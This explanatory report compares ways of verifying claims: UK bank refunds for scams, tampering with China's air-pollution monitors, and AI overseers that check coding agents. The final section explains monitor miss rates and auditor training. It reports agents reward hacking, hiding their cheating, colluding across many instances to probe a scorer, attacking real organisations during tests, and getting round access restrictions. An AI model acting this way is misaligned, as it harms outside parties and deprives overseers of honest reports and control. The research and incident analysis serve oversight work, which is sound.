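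Some rejections are probably wrong. Five firms rejected about 20% of claims by value as ordinary disputes over goods or services, while others rejected 2% or less. Part of this gap comes from how firms record claims, since a call centre may filter out a dispute before anyone logs it as a scam.

Frontier's measure allows the best comparison over time. Repayment rose from 64% to 73% at firms that had belonged to the code and from 16% to 35% at the others. The UK Finance series shows no clear improvement on 2023, but its 2025 figure includes many claims for scams that happened before the rule began.

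### Did scams become rarer?

Frontier found that scam losses over Faster Payments were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in April to December 2023, after adjusting for a summer peak, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose to 44,600 by June 2025, mostly because of small purchase scams.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) seems to contradict this, because its total for APP scams rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million. But Frontier dates each loss by when the scam happened, whereas UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to realise what has happened, which means many of the claims closed in 2025 concern older scams. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports that losses to investment scams rose by 40%, to £221.5 million, a rise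 that accounts for about two thirds of the total increase.

Slow reporting can't explain all of the increase. Even without investment scams, UK Finance's figures for comparable payments were 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier. Losses rose again in the first half of 2026, by 22% to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). By then the rule had been in force for at least 15 months, so fewer of the claims could have been for scams that predated it. Some of the early improvement may have faded.

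It is also hard to know how much of the first-year fall the rule caused. Losses had already dropped by 18%, to £145 million, in the first half of 2024, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026). Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that UK Finance credited a 20% drop in cases that year to better detection and public awareness. But banks had known the final terms since December 2023 and may have started preparing early. When the rule took effect, it applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

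The best evidence that the rule had an effect comes from differences between firms. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money before the rule cut those rates by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%, and some didn't cut them at all. Unusually high rates tend to fall somewhat anyway, but interviews with the firms also suggest that the rule contributed. One firm outside the old code expected its annual repayments to reach £15 million to £20 million. Its chief executive led a review of its controls, and it began holding suspicious payments for investigation. Its losses were about 50% below forecast. A large code member said that the equal split had strengthened the case for monitoring incoming money, while its plans for outgoing payments hardly changed.

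Scammers also moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. This £39 million increase is more than half as large as the fall that Frontier measured, although nobody knows how much of the increase the rule caused. Scams between accounts at the same bank rose from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, mostly for small sums. Losses through crypto exchanges also grew, but they had started growing before the rule was final.

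### What it cost banks and their honest customers

Banks' total repayments hardly changed, because they repaid a larger share of smaller losses. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, including £31 million to £42 million for detecting and preventing fraud. One large bank spent £3.6 million on extra and more senior staff to question customers about risky payments. It now detects 53% of attempted scam payments by value before they go through, up from about 37% in 2021.

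Frontier estimates that victims are £73 million a year better off, £39 million from higher repayment and £34 million from fewer scams. This double-counts about £8 million, because the £39 million assumes that losses stayed at their old level. The £73 million fall in fraud exceeds the banks' extra costs by £17 million to £29 million, which is the net benefit. If the rule caused all the growth in international scams, and slowly reported scams had fallen as much as the others, the net effect would range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million.

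These figures leave out the harm from false rejects, such as delays to legitimate payments. Since 30 October 2024, a separate law has let banks hold suspicious payments for longer. Frontier found more delays and questions, mainly for crypto and international payments, suspected receivers of stolen money, and potentially vulnerable customers. Its summary gives no count of delayed payments or closed accounts. Before the rule, the PSR had estimated that delays and other inconvenience would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. The highest cost in that range would erase the lowest estimate of the net benefit.

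Most of the payments that software stops are probably legitimate. After the rule took effect, about 90 in every million Faster Payments were scams. For every million payments, software that caught half of the scams and wrongly flagged one legitimate payment in 1,000 would stop 45 scams and about 1,000 legitimate payments. One firm reported that its weekly alerts and the value of the fraud it prevented had both roughly tripled. If the share of false alarms stayed the same, the number of honest customers it interrupted also roughly tripled.

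### Do victims become careless?

A person who expects a refund has less reason to check a seller, a problem that economists call moral hazard. The regulator points out that banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. This is weak evidence against moral hazard, because banks can reject claims on this ground only for gross negligence. One bank had never done so, while another rejected 28% of claims by value this way. There are also no comparable rejection figures from before the rule.

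Other evidence gives better reason to doubt a large effect. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. The share of claims from repeat claimants began rising before October 2024 and didn't rise faster afterwards. Victims also suffer in ways that a refund doesn't repair, and 85% report long-term effects such as distress or shame.

Some banks worry most that customers will be careless with small purchases, such as trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. Purchase scams became more than 10% more common after the rule, which is consistent with this worry but also with banks' reports that scammers ask for several small payments to avoid alarms. For small purchases, the excess preserves most of the incentive to be careful. A victim who loses £150 gets back only £50 if the bank deducts a £100 excess, and one who loses £80 gets nothing. Firms outside the old code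 applied an excess in 93% of cases and former members in 53%, so some banks that worry about careless shoppers may not be making full use of it.

A customer could also invent a scam, for example by sending £10,000 to a friend and then asking for a refund. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as false, but they find it hard to prove a claim false within five days. Across 18 firms, suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 a quarter to 2,600. The whole increase came from larger firms outside the old code, so it may reflect their customers or controls more than the rule.

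### Small firms and online platforms

Frontier found no clear evidence that the rule had driven payment firms out of Britain or discouraged new ones. At most firms, repayment costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one they rose by 2.6%. The data cover only the first year, and a small firm with thin profits can't survive many years of such increases.

The complaint that online platforms pay nothing under the rule is correct. About two thirds of cases in 2025 began online, and these caused over 30% of losses, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. In earlier PSR data, phone calls and texts accounted for another 31% of losses. A platform that sells a scammer an advert keeps the fee and bears none of the victims' losses, much like a lender in the pandemic loan programme. The platform could also protect every bank's customers by removing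 the advert, so for some scams it is probably the cheapest cost avoider. But only banks can stop the payment or close the account that receives it, which is a reason to split the cost between banks and platforms instead of moving all of it to platforms.

UK Finance wants platforms and telecoms companies to take much more responsibility. The PSR has promised that by the end of 2026 it will publish data on which platforms fraudsters use.

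In June 2026, Britain was still the only country that required banks to repay victims of authorised scams, according to Seers, a Reuters journalist. European Union negotiators agreed on narrower rules in November 2025, but these have a long transition period and don't apply yet. A bank will have to refund a customer tricked by someone posing as that bank, and a platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up will have to compensate banks that repaid the victims. The need for protection seems to be growing in Ireland. The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams* that more than 10% of people said they were victims of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing scams in which a thief uses stolen login details. The bank pays if it neglected its duties,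 such as sending payment alerts. If the bank met its duties but a telecoms company failed to block scam texts, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The woman who sent £10,000 to a fake bank employee would get a full refund under the European rules, but Singapore's framework wouldn't cover her because she authorised the payment herself.

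## Air-pollution monitors that reduced false reporting

Chinese city officials used to supply the air-pollution readings by which the central government judged them. From 2012, the government introduced automatic monitors that sent readings straight to a national centre. Reported pollution jumped by about a third, although the air had probably not become dirtier. Automation made deception harder here because it took measurement away from the people who had a reason to falsify it. Some officials later found ways to influence the monitors too.

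### The jump on the day of automation

Since 2005, the central government has evaluated city leaders partly on environmental targets, as Fisman, Wang and Ye explain in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026). It also evaluates them on economic growth. Restricting a steelworks cleans the air but reduces the city's output, whereas understating the pollution had almost no drawbacks for the city. In effect, each city verified its own pollution claims.

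Cities switched to the monitors in three waves, in 2012, 2013 and 2014. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after the day each city switched. It found an immediate and lasting 35% increase in reported PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. If the monitors were accurate, earlier reports had shown a true level of 100 as about 74.

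The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) covers 654 stations in 123 cities and takes the dates from news reports. The jump, estimated separately for each city, averaged 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30% of the level after automation. The estimate was positive in more than 70% of the cities, and in 33 of them it was too large to put down to chance. If no city had been cheating, about three would have shown such a result by luck.

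Weather, traffic and factory output all change the amount of dust in the air, but there is no reason to expect them to change in each city on the day it switches on its monitors. Cities switched on their monitors on different dates, so a single national event can't explain the jumps either.

Satellite data also make a real increase unlikely. In *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used satellite-based estimates across China from 2008 to 2017 and found that automation slightly reduced citywide pollution, though the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Their estimates are for PM2.5, which consists of finer particles, but a real rise of a third in PM10 would probably have affected them noticeably.

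The satellite data can't rule out that the new monitors gave higher readings than the old ones would have if used honestly. But a change of equipment should have raised readings nearly everywhere, so it explains the differences between cities less well.

Greenstone and colleagues also found that online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation. The increase is weak evidence that the old readings were false, because people would also have looked for masks if the air had really become worse. It does show that residents noticed the new figures and took them seriously.

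### Taking the measurement away from the city

The Chinese monitors took the collection of evidence away from officials, whereas insurers' photo apps leave it to the claimant. An official who wanted a lower figure could no longer change it before sending it to Beijing. To lower a reading, someone had to alter the air entering the monitor, and do so again whenever pollution rose. This took more effort than changing a number and was more likely to leave traces.

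The central government could have gained some of this benefit by sending its own inspectors with hand-held instruments. If the new machines had sent their readings through the city's environmental bureau, officials could have kept changing them. Greenstone and colleagues can't separate the effect of the machine from that of the new reporting line, because both changed on the same day. But the machine made the new reporting line practical. Fisman and colleagues note that the central government lacked the professional staff to run nearly 1,500 stations itself.

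The false reports had also hurt honest cities. If two cities each had a true level of 100 and one reported 74, the honest one would have looked 35% more polluted in a national ranking. Its leaders might have lost a promotion for reporting accurately, much as an honest claimant loses money through a false reject.

### What residents gained

Residents bore most of the loss from the false readings. Someone who believed the air was moderately clean might let a child with asthma play outside or decide against buying an air filter. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that people had bought too little protection, which probably did real harm to their welfare.

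Barwick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *From Fog to Smog*, studied the whole monitoring programme, which also published the readings in real time. People spent less time in polluted outdoor air and more money on protective products, which reduced deaths from pollution. By a conservative estimate, the health benefits were about ten times the programme's cost. Some of these benefits came from giving people figures they had never had before, rather than from ending false reporting.

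Nobody can now compensate residents for the years of bad information, and anyone who fell ill would find it very hard to prove that a particular reading caused the illness. Residents also bought their own masks and filters.

The monitors improved pollution reporting much more than they improved the air. Axbard and Deng found in *Informed Enforcement* that real-time monitors led officials to penalise local polluters more often and choose their targets better, and that total pollution fell. Fisman and colleagues put that fall at between 0.42 and 0.86 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre. The average correction to the PM10 reports was more than 30 times as large as that fall, although the two figures measure different pollutants.

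### Cotton in the sampler

A monitor that measures and transmits accurately can still produce misleading readings if somebody changes the air around it. InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, summarises a case from Xi'an, a large city in central China. In February 2016, one of the city's stations moved to the roof of a university building. During the move, a man got hold of the key and memorised the password to the monitors. He and others then repeatedly stuffed cotton yarn into the samplers, which restricted the airflow. They also deleted surveillance footage.

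The station sent its readings to the national centre every hour, and the centre noticed during an audit that they were unusually low. The court compared its PM10 readings with those from nearby stations:

| March 2016 | Tampered station | Nearby stations, average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 pm to 10 pm | 361 to 213 (down 41%) | 316 to 361 (up 14%) |
| 6 March, 4 pm to 5 pm | 188 to 426 (up 127%) | 318 to 310 (down 3%) |
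| 6 March, 5 pm to 7 pm | 426 to 309 (down 27%) | 310 to 304 (down 2%) |

The sudden rise on 6 March may have come when somebody took the cotton out. Fisman and colleagues cite a report that officials in Xi'an did this when the readings became suspiciously low and put it back when pollution rose.

In June 2017, the court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer system, reasoning that the sampler was part of such a system. One of them, who had only asked for lower readings and let the others carry on, received 19 months.

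The tampering in Linfen, a coal-mining city in Shanxi province, was more organised. Zou (2018), in *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation*, reports that in March 2017 the head of the city's environmental bureau told an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. The people who did the work were promised 3,000 yuan (about $460) a month and received masks, hats and helmets to hide their identity. They interfered with six stations more than 100 times in a year. A court later sentenced 16 people, including the former head of the bureau, to terms of four months to two years.

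SHINE's *North China city criticized for environmental offenses* reports that the ministry counted nearly 100 acts of tampering, and describes the six stations as the city's own network. This may be why the scheme lasted so long, since comparing neighbouring stations, which exposed the single false one in Xi'an, works poorly when all the stations in a city are wrong together. If about 100 acts of tampering led to one investigation, each act carried only about a 1% risk of triggering one.

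Other people sprayed water near the stations, which makes dust settle. *Officials blasted for literally watering down bad air data* (Li, 2018) reports such cases in Jiangxi and Henan provinces. One water-truck driver lost his job. The ministry admitted that repeated attempts to alter the data showed that officials were not being punished effectively.

### Cleaning the air around the monitor

Prosecutions, like the insurers' fraud totals, can't show how common the cheating was. Yang and colleagues measured a milder response, in which officials cleaned up the areas around the monitors. Before automation, pollution had followed similar trends in monitored and unmonitored areas. Afterwards, it was 3.2% lower within 3 kilometres of a monitor than in unmonitored areas.

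The researchers found 121 official documents from 72 cities that called for special measures near monitors, such as limits on coal, dust or traffic. Those cities are about a fifth of the 367 in the national network, and the count leaves out any city that did the same without writing it down. Satellite images also suggested less industrial activity and more humid air near the monitors, and the humidity would fit with spraying. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities with a history of falsified data.

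People who lived near a monitor did breathe cleaner air, so this isn't fraud in the same sense as the cotton. But the average of a city's monitors overstates how much the whole city improved. Richer urban residents also benefited disproportionately, because developed areas have more monitors.

### The firms that ran the stations

Even with direct transmission, city environmental bureaus kept operating and maintaining the monitors until 2016, when the central government handed the work to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms itself, gave each of them cities in several provinces, and did not assign them to their home cities. These rules would have made it hard for a city to pressure its monitoring firm.

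A city could still hire the same firm for other work, such as monitoring an industrial zone. Fisman and colleagues studied 431 contracts between local governments and the six firms. Among pairs of cities and firms that did business with each other between 2015 and 2018, the chance of a contract in a given quarter was 12.5% in 2015. After the reform, that chance rose 16.6 percentage points more for pairs in which the firm also ran the city's national stations than for other pairs. The difference came from cities whose party secretary, the most powerful local official, was still young enough for promotion.

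After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3.3% to 5%, while satellite measurements did not change. The city had the same monitors as before, but the firm in charge of them now stood to gain from results that pleased the city, like the pandemic lenders who earned a fee for each approval. This is the best evidence in the Chinese case that who controls a verifier can matter more than whether it is a machine.

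Nobody saw the firms falsify anything, and the cities that signed these contracts were already more polluted than the others. The ground readings fell, though, and the satellite readings didn't. A contract might have an innocent explanation, that working in a city helped a firm learn what its government needed, but that wouldn't account for the difference in readings. Rain also lowered pollution readings less after a city had signed a contract, as one would expect if somebody was already spraying water on dry days.

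The contracts also shifted air-pollution penalties from factories within 15 kilometres of a station to more distant ones, which tend to be smaller and less polluting. Among cities that were more polluted at the start, those with the contracts reduced their PM2.5 by about 0.56 micrograms less than those without. In a rough calculation, Fisman and colleagues estimate that this difference would cancel most or all of the improvement that Axbard and Deng found.

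Even so, the new distortion looks much smaller than the old one. A reading that is 3% to 5% too low is a better guide for residents than one that is 26% too low. The comparison is loose because the 3% to 5% measures only the change after a contract and leaves out any tampering already going on.

### Outside data and penalties

Satellites are useful for catching false readings because city officials can't tamper with them. But they measure pollution near the ground much less precisely than stations. They can reveal a pattern across hundreds of cities, but would probably have missed monitors blocked with cotton for a few hours, as in Xi'an. Some of the most detailed satellite-based pollution maps also rely partly on ground readings. Fisman and colleagues avoided these maps because a false ground reading could produce a correlated error in the map used to check it.

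Before January 2017, people who falsified environmental data usually faced only administrative penalties, according to Zou. The tampering in Linfen began after such tampering had become a criminal offence, so the threat of prison did not deter everyone. Officials there may have thought they were unlikely to be caught.

The *生态环境监测条例* (2025), a regulation on environmental monitoring from China's State Council that took effect in January 2026, sets fines of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan for interfering with a monitoring station. A monitoring firm that falsifies data can be fined up to 2 million yuan and lose the right to do such work, and the people responsible face bans of five years or more. Anyone whose violation causes a loss to others must compensate them.

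The regulation also forbids monitoring firms from accepting jobs that may create a conflict of interest. Depending on how officials interpret it, the rule could cover a firm that runs a city's national stations and sells other services to the same city. Fisman and colleagues suggest that a ban on selling those other services might have discouraged firms from bidding to run the stations.

Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) reports that the environment minister still called fraud by monitoring agencies a serious problem in September, a month after a new environmental code banned interference with sampling. These agencies can also work for companies that have to measure their own emissions, so the minister's warning doesn't show how often the national air stations still give false readings.

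## AI models that check other AI models

China's pollution readings became more accurate once city officials no longer supplied them. AI companies face a similar choice about whether to rely on an AI agent's own account when they check what it does. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own by running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. It can explain why its next step is safe, but the explanation may be wrong, and a checker that relies on it may approve an unsafe step.

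### From a proposed command to a decision

The agent first proposes an action, such as deleting a file. An AI overseer compares the proposal with the user's instructions, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. An overseer can also review finished work, for instance by looking for bugs in code the agent wrote.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its users before it ran most commands. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an overseer that can give this approval instead. The agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, because reading changes nothing and users can review the edits afterwards. Most other actions go to a second model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time), which gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. It reviews the action again, this time reasoning step by step, only if its first answer is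 no.

When the overseer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

The overseer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's comments or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic left out the comments so that they could not sway the overseer toward a bad decision. It left out the files and web pages because an attacker might have hidden instructions in them. Without this extra text, the overseer also did better on a test of overeager actions.

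The overseer's rules treat anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a program) and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, the overseer should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

### Misses and false alarms

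Anthropic tested the overseer on its employees' ordinary work, on dangerous actions from real sessions, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Number tested | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also contains only actions an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out dangers nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the overseer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

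If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), an overseer with these error rates would block 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in every 100,000, along with about 400 safe ones. About five in six blocks would therefore be mistakes. The company can accept many more false alarms than Michigan could, because the agent can usually try again after a mistaken block, while a false alarm in Michigan could cost someone their tax refund.

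The miss rate depends heavily on the test. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the overseer with artificial cases and suggested improvements, and the miss rate on such attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. An outside test found a miss rate of 81% on 128 ambiguous tasks, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

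### People who click "approve"

The overseer replaced approval by Claude Code users, who had accepted 93% of requests according to Anthropic's first account and 97% according to its August 2026 account. Most requests were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), and the overseer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the overseer's rate stayed the same.

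The testers worked in an environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. But the gap is large, and without the overseer there is often no check at all, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

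Clicking "approve" without reading can be reasonable. Suppose reading a command takes 50 cents' worth of time, and one command in 10,000 would do $1,000 of damage. Even a perfect reader would prevent an average of only 10 cents of damage per command. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or do the latter and check the result. The benefit of checking is proportional to the system's error rate, so a better system gives the worker less reason to look for the errors that remain.

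In one model of delegation, a small difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to check the work and the other to hand over the task without checking. The employer may lose from the lack of checking even when the worker gains, because the worker saves effort while the employer bears more of the damage. Users do pay attention when a request seems to deserve it. When Claude Code asks them to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

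### The solver and the auditor

A deployed overseer keeps checking no matter how little it finds. But if a company trains the overseer as well as the agent, the overseer can learn to check less, like the inspector in the inspection game. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues at Princeton University study this problem in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026). One model, the solver, gives answers, and another, the auditor, decides whether to audit them. Rewards during training make each model more likely to repeat the behavior that was rewarded.

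The solver gets a normal reward unless an audit shows that its answer was misaligned, which here means wrong or misleading in a way its trainers don't want. It then gets a lower reward, usually a negative one. The solver is also assumed to get some extra benefit from a misaligned answer, called the temptation, which is left over from ordinary training because people tend to reward answers that sound convincing. The auditor gets a reward for each misaligned answer it catches, loses some reward for every audit, and gets a further penalty if the answer turns out to be fine.

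Misalignment brings the solver the temptation but risks the gap between its normal reward and its reward when caught. It is indifferent when

**share audited = temptation / (normal reward − reward when caught)**

The auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when

**share aligned = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty)**

As in the inspection game, a larger penalty changes how much the auditor checks but not how often the solver behaves well. For example, let the temptation be 2, the normal reward 1 and the reward when caught −3. Let the auditor get 19 for a catch and pay 1 for an audit and 1 for a false alarm. The second column of results below lowers the solver's reward when caught to −7, and the third instead raises the auditor's reward for a catch to 39:

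| | Original rewards | Larger penalty for the solver | Larger reward for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers audited | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Answers aligned | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Misaligned answers that pass, as a share of all answers | 5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

The larger penalty halves the auditing and lets 50% more misaligned answers through. Rewarding the auditor more for each catch works better, because auditing then remains worthwhile even when misaligned answers are rarer.

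Agarwal and colleagues point out that training won't necessarily bring two models to this balance or keep them there. Each model changes gradually in response to the other, and the balance isn't stable. They therefore used a third program to adjust the rewards. After each round of training, it measured how well the pair was doing and picked one of eight sets of rewards for the next round.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver either wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor could respond with a short test meant to expose a bug. The researchers ran the program against known tests to find out who was right. The scoring gave the most credit for correct programs, some for errors the auditor caught, and a little for declining, and it deducted heavily for errors nobody caught.

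At the start, 61.9% of the solver's responses were incorrect programs, which the researchers call hallucinations. After 80 rounds with changing rewards, the rate was 28.6%, which is 52% lower than the 59.8% reached with the best fixed-reward method. A solver trained alone for the same number of steps ended at 62.2%.

On 400 tasks from a different benchmark, the solver's rate of incorrect programs was 56.8%, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward methods. Part of this improvement came from declining more often rather than writing better programs, and the solver completed fewer tasks correctly than the fixed-reward method. This may still be a good trade-off for someone who can't recognise a faulty program.

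Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so luck could explain some of the difference. They could also use known tests to check easily and reliably whether the auditor was right, which most overseers cannot do. An auditor that reviews a legal memo or a business plan would have to learn from less certain feedback.

### Mistakes that checkers share

Even an accurate overseer adds little if it tends to miss the same things as the other checks. In Anthropic's experiment, the overseer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or 5%. They refused about 15% of the commands that the overseer blocked. Requiring both a person and the overseer to approve every command would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, barely more than the 89% that the overseer stopped alone.

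Two AI models may share even more weaknesses, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random mistakes on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them.

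A company gains less from a second overseer that tends to miss the same dangerous actions as the first. If each overseer misses 17% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, only 2.9% get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 8.5% get past both.

Models also tend to be too generous when they judge work similar to their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to the judge's.

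Asking an agent to report on itself is an even weaker check. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, asked models that had tried to cheat during tests whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and an overseer built from the same model could misunderstand them in the same way.

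### How often agents cheat

Many agents get their score from an automatic check, such as tests that a program has to pass. An agent that gets the score without doing the task is "reward hacking". The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents do this in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

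InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

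These rates come from test scenarios, so they probably don't match those in everyday work. The differences between models are more informative, and they affect how much cheating goes undetected. An overseer that missed 17% of the cheating would let it through in about 0.1% of runs with the best model and 11% with the worst. A company may therefore gain more by switching to a different agent than by improving the overseer.

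Models also cheat more on some tasks than others. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, where the model has to find a hidden piece of data within set limits, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Cheating can greatly mislead a scorer. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a similar study of 22 models, found that they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

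Cheating can spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When there were no submissions to see yet and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Other agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected submission, so an overseer that blocks a submission should probably also hide it from them.

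Less is known about ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified incidents that people reported online. It classes about 79% as causing no damage or a recoverable loss, 618 as hard to recover from, and 121 as severe. Nobody knows how many sessions went well, so these reports don't show how often such incidents happen.

### Who was affected, and whether anything was watching

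Some of the most serious known incidents happened during safety tests, when the usual protections were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which AISI let agents use the open internet and switched off the developers' filters. The agents' task was to solve a challenge on a simulated network, but in 10 of 122 runs they also acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5.

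In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer in charge. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. No overseer was watching the agents as they worked. A general security system detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped the tests within an hour. AISI (2026) has since improved its monitoring.

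Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An overseer that trusted Mythos 5's stated reasons could have mistaken a real attack for a harmless exercise. This is another reason to judge an agent's actions separately from its explanations.

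*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models also gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during Anthropic's own tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it. The tests also ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic found the three cases later by having AI agents search about 141,000 records of past tests. The search left out some records of tests with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other cases as serious. An overseer's detection rate doesn't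 account for misses like the fourth incident, which the first search missed because it never examined the record.

OpenAI's agents caused a larger incident in July. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The aim seems to have been mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their test worked. The attempt to fool a verifier therefore harmed a company unconnected to the test.

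Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe cases, including some on US government websites. For example, Claude worked around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Any monitoring in place did not stop the submission. Anthropic considers the real-world effects of these cases minimal. It briefed the White House on the government cases and notified each agency involved.

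In other cases, an overseer was present and worked. Anthropic reports that the Claude Code overseer stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload had failed, and that it blocked commands that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Anthropic chose which successes to report, so they can't be compared with the other incidents to estimate how often overseers work. The incidents in AISI's test are evidence of what can happen without a dedicated monitor, but they provide little evidence of how well one would have performed.

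### Where the comparison with human fraud fails

A person who pads an insurance claim may lose money, insurance cover or freedom. An AI model owns nothing and can't pay a fine. Its developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw it, but there is little reason to assume that a model fears these as a person fears prison. When Agarwal and colleagues say a model has an incentive, they mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely.

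Blocking an action therefore doesn't automatically deter the next one. A coding agent whose developer has finished training it may try the same dangerous command for the next user, even if the overseer has blocked it many times. The inspection game's deterrent effect returns only if the developer uses those blocks in further training. False accepts are also more harmful in training than in insurance, where an insurer that pays a false claim loses money, because rewarding an undetected cheat teaches the model to cheat again.

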